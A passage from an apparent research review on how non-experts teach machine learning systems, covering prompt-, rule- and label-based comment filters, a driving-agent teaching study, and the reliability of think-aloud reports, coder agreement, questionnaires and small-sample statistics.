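People who wrote prompts reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes, on average, and after that they changed their prompts less and less. Filters made from rules or labels started lower but kept improving. The F1 score for prompts was 0.155 higher than for rules after five minutes and 0.105 higher after 15. If the gap had kept closing at that rate, rules would have caught up after about another 20 minutes, but the trend might not have continued.

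Which method people found easiest to start with depended on what they knew about the comments they didn't want. Those who could describe a general kind of comment, such as hate speech, found prompts easiest. Those who wanted to avoid one topic or event preferred rules, because a short list of words was enough. Those who could recognize an unwanted comment but not explain what was wrong with it preferred labeling examples. One participant trusted the algorithm to find the pattern more than they trusted themselves to describe it.

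Refining a filter requires finding out why it made a particular mistake and correcting that without disturbing the rest. People who wrote rules could see which phrase had triggered a removal, although no list of phrases can capture context. People who labelled comments could not trace a mistake to any one label. People who wrote prompts could see which prompt was responsible, but often not how the model had interpreted it. For example, one filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", perhaps because of a prompt about harmful descriptions, and the person who wrote the prompts had no idea why.

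Participants had the most trouble teaching differences of degree. One could not get the model to separate mild insults, such as calling someone a fool, from seriously harmful attacks. Another could not get it to distinguish a threat from an ordinary use of the word "shoot". Both knew the difference, but an instruction that expresses it has to draw a boundary through many borderline cases, and the model already had a default boundary.

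Many participants responded by returning to the other two methods inside their prompts. Some listed forbidden words. Others pasted in comments that the filter had got wrong, and four people included more than five such examples. This did not always work. One participant complained that the model still failed to remove a comment copied directly into the prompt, a mistake that a nearest-neighbour classifier could not make.

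Precision hardly improved with any method after the first few minutes. When using rules or prompts, people tended to add new categories of unwanted comments. They seldom made existing categories more specific, which they found harder. Each new category can raise recall, but it also adds false alarms.

### Testing a prompt on too few cases

Wang and colleagues gave their participants comments to test their filters on. People who write prompts on their own have to think of their own tests. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched ten people try to build a tutorial chatbot with a tool that let them test its responses to unexpected inputs. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs, and three had little or no programming experience, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a funder's profile of one of the researchers.

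Participants tried ideas as they occurred to them and struggled to make systematic progress. They generalized from very few cases and wrote prompts that resembled instructions to another person. The researchers noted that non-experts who train models have similar difficulties.

A small test is even less informative if the model's answers vary. Suppose a chatbot answers a certain question well 60% of the time, however its prompt is worded. Its author sees a bad answer, rewords the prompt and tries the question again. The new answer will be good 60% of the time, so the author will usually believe that the rewording fixed the problem and may carry the useless phrase into every later prompt. Running the old and new prompts ten times each would give a much better idea of whether the change had helped.

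Some people treat a language model like a search engine rather than a person. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) reports a study of 16 people who used an assistant for help with software. One thought it worked the "same as a search engine", and another typed in keywords from the task and needed several rounds of clarification. Only two people broke the task into steps and got the output they wanted. The researchers gave participants guidelines for writing prompts, but participants found it quicker to keep adjusting their own prompts.

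Studies of beginners who ask a model to write computer code help explain what goes wrong. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) observed 120 beginners who had to describe what they wanted, judge whether the code was correct and edit the prompt if it was not. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues found in *Substance Beats Style* that leaving out information the model needs mattered more to such beginners' failures than lacking technical vocabulary.

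That distinction helps us judge how far the older results still apply. Current models handle clumsy wording much better than those of 2023 did, so vocabulary problems should matter less. But no model can reliably infer a preference that its user has not expressed. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, 2026) found that a 45-minute lesson with guided practice probably helped people without a computing background specify what they wanted, though the effect was modest.

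### Teaching a car with words and a gamepad

*InterPReT* combines instructions and examples in a system for teaching an agent to drive in a racing game, where a beginner can easily describe good driving but may not be able to demonstrate it.

The person's instructions go to a language model (GPT-5 mini), which turns them into a small program. An instruction about keeping to a certain speed might become

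gas = w × (desired speed − current speed)

The language model makes a first guess at the numbers, and ordinary machine learning then adjusts them so that the program's actions match the person's as closely as possible. With a desired speed of 60, a current speed of 40 and w = 0.01, the program sets the gas pedal to 0.2. The program also ignores everything that the instructions and the language model left out. If the driver wobbled at a certain point on the track, the agent can't learn to copy the wobble, because the formula for the gas has no term for it.

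The researchers recruited 39 people. Four did not finish, and the researchers excluded one whose agent drove exceptionally badly. That left 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. After practising with a gamepad, 17 people taught by instruction and demonstration. The other 17 gave only demonstrations, from which a standard neural network learned. Everyone taught on a single track, could retrain and test the agent as often as they liked, and decided when to stop. People could earn a bonus of up to $5, depending on the agent's speed on that track.

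On the training track under normal conditions, agents taught with instructions and agents taught without them were about equally fast (51.5 and 49.6, p = .64). The researchers then tested the agents in conditions their teachers had not set up.

| Test | Advantage with instructions | 95% confidence interval | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 | .034 |
| Training track, unusual starting positions | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 | .040 |
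| Training track, random disturbances to the controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 | .042 |

All three advantages are significant, but the intervals are wide, so the real benefit could be large or very small. The group with instructions also needed less driving data (an average of 5,455 against 9,699, p = .02). The paper calls these figures numbers of demonstrations, but their size suggests that they count single time steps, which would be about three and a half minutes of driving compared with six and a half.

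The language model contributed its own knowledge of driving, so the instructions were not the only difference between the two groups. To separate the effects of the instructions and this knowledge, the researchers reused the first group's demonstrations with a program that the language model had written without any instructions. This program did worse in every condition, as did a version that used the instructions only to choose features for a neural network. Both what people said and the form of the program therefore seem to have mattered.

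Their instructions were short, averaging 55 tokens (words or parts of words) per person, and ranged from "Stay within the grey track" to "Desired speed is 70." The software displayed a summary of the agent's strategy, and some people borrowed its terms, which meant that someone with no coding experience could edit part of the program by name. For example, when a summary mentioned a variable called "border" that indicated sharp corners, one participant used it to define a straight road in the next instruction.

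The system cannot combine instructions and demonstrations in every way a human pupil could. If a person says "go fast" but drives slowly, the agent learns that "fast" means that slow speed. It also cannot follow "go faster than my demonstrations", because all its final numbers come from those demonstrations.

People could not tell how well their agents generalised. Those who had given instructions rated their agent's performance on the training track more highly than the other group did (p = .039), although the measured speeds were similar. Their agents did perform better on new tracks, but the two groups' expectations for new tracks did not differ significantly. Participants could vary the starting position but could not try another track, so they had no way to see this advantage.

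### Which habits carry over from examples to words?

Weak testing is the problem that reappears most clearly. The chatbot designers, like many people who train classifiers, judged their work on a handful of cases. Instructions may make this problem worse, because an instruction like "remove threats" seems to cover every threat, while a teaching set of ten photos looks small.

People also still prefer adding to what they have taught over narrowing it. The non-experts whom Yang and colleagues interviewed repaired their models by adding data and never removed a feature, and the people who wrote filters added categories instead of making existing ones more precise. To narrow, a person has to work out which part of their earlier teaching was too broad, whereas adding requires only one new idea.

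People have less reason to keep some other habits once they can give instructions. Someone who thinks that a machine learns by repetition may give it 30 near-identical photos, but nobody has to write the same instruction 30 times. Sophie's trainers rewarded an empty bowl because they had no other way to ask the robot to pick it up. With instructions, they could have asked directly. When people can express themselves more freely, they do seem to separate judgement from advice. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) sorted the ways people would teach a robot into five groups, with praise and punishment in one and advice on how to correct a mistake in another. A further group was deliberately standing back to watch, either to encourage independence or to test what the robot had learned.

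People still use examples when they can also give instructions. Filter writers used them whenever they could recognise a difference but not describe it, and the drivers in the *InterPReT* study needed them to set numbers that few people could have stated.

It is less clear how these habits change over months of use. The longer studies have mostly involved robots. In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot* (2023), 40 people taught a robot over 200 sessions. In *How Non-experts Kinesthetically Teach a Robot over Multiple Sessions*, by Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues, 28 beginners spent five sessions teaching a humanoid robot cleaning tasks by moving its body. There appears to be no comparable study of non-experts repeatedly correcting a language-model agent. Such a study would be valuable because the person's wishes may change as well as the agent. One participant in the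 filter study worried that people might stop minding some comments without realizing it, and that their written rules would keep removing them.

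## How reliable are think-aloud reports and questionnaires?

Much of the evidence about how non-experts teach comes from what they told researchers, and people sometimes describe their own teaching inaccurately. One crowdworker praised varied angles just after submitting 90 photos with no variation. Researchers could check this against the photos, but photos and logs don't record why someone moved a jar to the stove, so researchers still have to ask. How reliable the answer is depends on when they ask and how they word the question.

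### From instruction to coded transcript

A think-aloud study asks participants to say whatever comes to mind. In *Lost in Translation*, Cheng, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) used the method with ten people, who each spent 30 minutes designing objects, such as a phone holder, in 3D modelling software. The researcher kept their camera and microphone off, speaking only to say "Please keep talking" after 15 seconds of silence.

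Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers split the text wherever a speaker paused, which gave them 1,165 utterances. They took a codebook from earlier research, tried it on one session, revised it and applied it to the rest. About 36% of the utterances described what the designer was doing, 29% gave a reason for it and 15% described a difficulty.

Coding think-aloud reports by hand is slow. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 640 people to think aloud while solving puzzles that required making 24 from four numbers. Two of the researchers needed an average of 8 hours 15 minutes to code 50 attempts. At that pace, all 4,947 usable attempts would have taken 816 hours. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coded them in under two hours for $74, although it agreed with the two researchers significantly less than they agreed with each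 other.

Some people hardly talk during think-aloud studies, so the data over-represent people who talk easily. In one study, the software reminded participants to speak whenever they had been too quiet for 20 seconds, but about a fifth of the attempts still contained nothing relevant, and 541 of the 640 participants provided usable data.

### Voicing a thought and explaining it

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can reliably report only what they are attending to, which they hold briefly in short-term memory. They distinguished three levels of verbalisation:

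- Level 1: the person says aloud something that is already in words, such as a sum they are doing in their head.
- Level 2: the person puts a thought into words that was not verbal before, such as a mental image of the jar in another room.
- Level 3: the person picks out certain thoughts to report, or explains them, as when a researcher asks why they took a photo.

Levels 1 and 2 may slow people down but should not change the course of their thinking. Level 3 can change it, because people have to attend to something they would otherwise ignore.

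Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested this distinction in a meta-analysis of 94 studies. According to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019), they found that voicing thoughts did not change performance on average, but having to give further information, such as explanations, improved it. This is a problem for researchers who want to know how people work when nobody is questioning them. There are exceptions to the average, as in one experiment where older adults who only thought aloud during a reasoning test gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points, while younger adults gained nothing.

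The number puzzles fit the theory fairly well. People who thought aloud took longer than a silent group of 60 (125 seconds against 118, p = .008). They also solved slightly fewer puzzles (49% against 53%, p = .067), but the two groups found the same puzzles hard. MeasuringU, a company that studies usability testing, reports larger effects in its own data, where thinking aloud adds about 20% to task time and tends to double the number of dropouts.

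None of these tasks involved training a model, and both effects could matter more during training. Unlike a classifier, an agent learning from rewards keeps acting while its trainer talks. If it takes two actions a second and talking delays the trainer's key press by one second, the praise arrives two actions late and may reinforce the wrong action. Thinking aloud could therefore change what the agent learns as well as how long the training takes.

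Explaining a choice can change how a person teaches the model in the next round. Suppose a researcher asks, "Why did you photograph the cumin there?" The person notices that every photo shows the same worktop and carries the jar to another room. The researcher then records a varied teaching set that the person would not have made without the question. To detect this effect, researchers need to compare the teaching sets and model accuracy with those of a group that works in silence.

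Even asking for a rating can change how people perform. Double and Birney found in their experiments that asking people how confident they were after each item of a reasoning test helped those who already trusted their reasoning and hindered those who did not. Asking trainers after every round how sure they are of the model might similarly encourage some and discourage others.

### Things that are hard to put into words

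People who teach with drawings, sounds or gestures often rely on knowledge they can't easily describe. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) found that describing a face made people worse at recognising it later, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Flegal and Anderson (2008) found a similar effect in golf. Skilled golfers who spent five minutes describing how they had putted then needed twice as many putts to sink three in a row as those who had done an unrelated task. Less skilled golfers showed no significant effect.

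Ericsson (2002) interprets overshadowing within the 1980 framework, and contrasts freely expressing thoughts with the procedures that cause the effect. Five minutes of detailed description is very different from a remark such as "that one's too dark". So brief comments from a musician training a gesture recogniser probably do little harm, but describing the gesture at length between rounds might change the next recording. Missing comments are also hard to interpret, because a cellist may feel that a bow stroke was wrong without having words for it.

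### What a silent recording leaves out

Cheng and colleagues also tested how much the spoken comments added. Ten experts each reviewed two recordings, one with sound and one without, and gave the designers advice. Without sound, one expert mistook a glue stick for a bolt or cylinder, and thought the designer had stopped because of an error when the designer was measuring a real bolt. Designers working on their own projects rated 62% of the advice about the product itself as helpful when the expert had heard them, and 28% when the expert had not.

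A log of someone training a classifier can be misread in the same ways. A two-minute gap between photos might mean the person was confused, fetching another jar or answering the door.

But the comments were far from complete. After hearing the advice, one designer realised they had never mentioned how they would manufacture the object or why they had left such a large tolerance. Another estimated that explaining everything clearly would leave time for about 5% of the work. The designers also knew that someone would watch the recordings, and the instructions suggested openings such as "It's important to...", which invite explanation. In a study of another think-aloud tool for designers, *PointAloud* (2026), some participants said that speaking helped them reflect and organise their thoughts, so talking may have changed the process it was supposed to reveal.

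### Asking afterwards

A retrospective interview can't slow down or change the training, because the training is already over, but it relies on memory. According to Ericsson and Simon, people can report some of their thoughts directly if a researcher asks immediately after a short task. After many similar steps, the memories interfere with each other. Someone who has taken 90 photos of three jars is unlikely to remember what they were thinking when they took the fortieth.

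When people can't remember a reason, they may infer one. Ericsson and Simon cite work by Nisbett and Wilson in which people identified the causes of their own past behaviour no more accurately than observers did. Watching a recording of the session helps people remember, but it also gives them the evidence an observer would use to guess their reasons. A person who sees themselves carry the cumin to the stove may say they wanted to vary the background, when in fact they were clearing the worktop.

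The wording of the question affects how much an answer is worth. Three versions, adapted from an example by Ericsson and Simon, run from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. "Did you move the jar to change the background?" "Yes."
2. "Did you have a reason for moving the jar?" "Yes, to change the background."
3. "What were you thinking here?" "All my photos had the same worktop, so I moved it."

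Anyone could answer yes to the first question without remembering anything. Participants can tell from the second question, but not from the third, that the researcher expects a reason.

People thinking aloud leave out steps that have become automatic and thoughts they are too busy to voice. When interviewed afterwards, they leave out ideas they considered briefly and forgot, and can add reasons they thought of later. One compromise is to let people train in silence, use the log to pick a few moments, such as the first photo after an error, and ask about those straight away.

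### Do the coders agree?

Once researchers have a transcript, two of them usually code part of it separately. Simple percentage agreement can mislead, because two people who assigned codes at random would still agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each code. Suppose two coders mark which of 100 comments mention testing the model.

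| | Common code | Rare code |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark the comment | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first marks it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second marks it | 5 | 5 |
| Neither marks it | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

With the common code, each coder marks half of the comments, so they would agree half the time by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. With the rare code, each marks only ten comments. By chance, they would both mark a comment 1% of the time and both leave it unmarked 81% of the time, so most of the 90% agreement comes from comments that obviously have nothing to do with testing. Both coders marked only five of the 15 comments that at least one of them marked.

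A high kappa shows that two people applied a codebook in the same way. They could still make the same mistake, such as counting every mention of "different angles" as a strategy of varying the examples. Kappa also can't show that the codes capture what matters, or that the participants' words matched their thoughts.

### From one rating to a scale

*Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) reserves the term "Likert scale" for a set of related statements whose ratings add up to one score, though researchers often use the term for any row of numbers from 1 to 7. A single statement is a Likert item. One item may be enough to measure something simple, but trust has several aspects, and a person's answer to any one statement depends partly on chance. Adding up several answers averages out some of this chance variation. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items.

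The items should also measure the same thing. A common check is Cronbach's alpha, for which 0.7 is the usual minimum. If k items have an average correlation of r with each other, its standardised form is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the items in a questionnaire have a weak average correlation of 0.3 with each other, Cronbach's alpha is 0.56 for three items and 0.81 for ten. A long questionnaire can therefore pass this check of internal consistency even if its items are only loosely related.

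Schrum and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that used such ratings, all from the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2016 and 2019. Only three both designed their scales properly and analysed them with suitable tests. Some papers tested many items separately without allowing for the higher chance of a false positive. When the reviewers applied a strict correction, about 40% of the results in those papers were no longer significant. The reviewers' standard was demanding, and statisticians still dispute parts of it, such as whether researchers may compare the averages of single items. Schrum and colleagues admit to having broken the rules themselves, and say that their review does not refute any paper's conclusions.

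The wording of a questionnaire also affects the answers. The review describes a study in which 60% of people agreed with a statement and 60% also agreed with its opposite. If people had answered consistently, at most 40% would have agreed with the opposite. Mixing positive and negative statements counteracts the tendency to agree, but negative statements confuse some people.

### Measuring trust and workload

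The most popular trust questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998; journal version 2000). It has 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". Its wide use makes studies easier to compare. However, according to the expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), the developers tested single words about trust, then turned them into statements without reporting how, and may never have tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues also found that the scale skews answers towards trust, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* (2019).

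Some statements may also make no sense for a particular system. For example, it is hard to say whether a spice recogniser is deceptive. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can you trust your trust measure?*, let some people mark trust items as not applicable to a robot and made others rate every item. The average scores did not differ significantly, but the researchers warn that people may still have interpreted the questions differently. Dropping or rewriting the awkward items produces a scale that earlier researchers did not test, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that this can easily undermine a validated measure.

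Researchers have measured trust in model-training experiments with quite different questionnaires. In their 2020 face-detector experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues averaged three ratings, including one on whether the system was easy to follow. Ghai and colleagues used eight items. Differences in trust results between two such studies may come partly from the questions.

Many researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Wall and colleagues' novices rated three of these. In the original version, people also choose which of each pair of the six mattered more, and their 15 choices determine each rating's weight. Many researchers skip this step and use an unweighted average. A low score is not always better in machine teaching. For example, carrying three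 jars into another room to photograph them takes more effort than photographing them where they stand, but it makes a better teaching set.

Ratings of a system can also depend on how well the person taught it. Dudley and Kristensson point out that people who don't notice the faults in their own teaching blame the system for the poor model that results.

### Small groups and obliging participants

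Many of these studies had about 12 people per group. Suppose two such groups rate their trust in a model from 1 to 7, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, and both groups average exactly 4.5. It is tempting to conclude that the two ways of training make no difference to trust. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0 ± 2.07 × 1.2 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ ±1.0

The result is therefore compatible with either method raising trust by a whole point. If the true difference were 0.6 points (half a standard deviation), a study of this size would have only about a one in five chance of finding a significant result. This chance is called the study's power, and raising it to four in five would take 64 people per group.

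Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 12 people per group, a difference has to reach about 1.0 points to be significant. If the true difference is 0.6, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least two thirds.

Double and Birney describe an experiment, probably with low statistical power, that tested whether giving confidence ratings affects simple visual judgements. The effect on accuracy was not significant, although people who gave ratings made more errors than those who did not on 80% of the stimuli.

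Adding participants does not correct a bias that pushes all the answers in the same direction. People may change their behaviour because a researcher is paying attention to them, or because they sense what the researcher hopes to find. Someone who has just spent an hour with the inventor of a tool may be too polite to call it useless. People may also enjoy a new tool for an afternoon but tire of it after a month. Payment can encourage people to finish quickly, or to claim falsely that they meet the entry requirements.

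Answers also depend on when researchers ask. The designers in Cheng and colleagues' study rated thinking aloud just after the task and again about two weeks later. One first rated it as a lot of effort, but later said the real problem was worrying about being on camera. The three who liked thinking aloud least became more willing to do it again after seeing that it led to better advice.

### Replacing people with simulated users

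Researchers can avoid these problems by writing a program that simulates the teacher, like the random clickers that Göpfert and colleagues compared with real people. Fatigue and the wish to please don't affect a simulated teacher, and it can repeat a session thousands of times. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, for example by making 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels wrong and measuring how much each learning algorithm's performance drops.

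Results from a simulated teacher apply to people only if they teach the way the program does. A program that mislabels 10% of photos at random is a poor substitute for a person who mislabels every photo taken in bad light, because random errors partly cancel out, while the classifier learns a false rule from consistent ones. Simulation is therefore most useful after a study of real people has shown which mistakes to simulate. It can't show whether anyone would understand or trust the model.

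### Combining the methods

*Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018) reviewed 19 papers from 2012 to 2017 and found that most evaluated only one aspect of a system. Some tested the algorithm and others its usability, but few looked closely at how the person and the algorithm worked together. Many tasks also have no agreed right answer to test against; for instance, only the user can decide which of their contacts belong in a group.

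The researchers who built EvoGraphDice used several methods to evaluate it. The system proposes new scatterplots of a data set and learns from the user's scores which ones are interesting. The researchers gave people a data set with a hidden pattern and logged every action. In the logs, the algorithm's predicted scores ranked the plots in a fairly similar order to people's own scores, and people who explored more consistently tended to reach a solution sooner. A separate study, in which experts explored their own data, showed that the system could help people form new hypotheses, which the first task could not have revealed.

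The table applies the same reasoning to studies of non-experts who train a model.

| Method | Strategy | Understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | What people gave and in what order, but not why | Whether people's predictions of the model were right, if the task included any | Which answers people accepted, but not their attitude |
| Think-aloud | Reasons as they arise, but talking may alter the teaching | Beliefs that people happen to voice | Passing doubts, which are hard to compare between people |
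| Retrospective interview | Reasons that people remember or infer | Beliefs in more detail, some of them formed during the interview | Why people think they accepted an answer |
| Questionnaire | What people believe they did | How well people think they understand, or what they know if the questions have right answers | Attitude at one moment, but not reliance |
| Test on new examples | Whether the teaching worked | Nothing directly | Whether trust is warranted |

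Suppose a person's phone mistakes curry for cumin, and the log shows that they then add ten photos of curry by the stove, saying as they do so, "It thinks black means cumin." The researcher shows them a picture of the curry beside a black kettle and asks how the phone will label it, then tests the model on photos that other people took in other kitchens. If the person predicts the label correctly and the model does well in the other kitchens, their explanation is probably close to the truth. If the model does well but the person predicts poorly, they have taught it successfully without understanding it. If the model does badly and the person still accepts its labels, they trust it too much, whatever they answered on the questionnaire.
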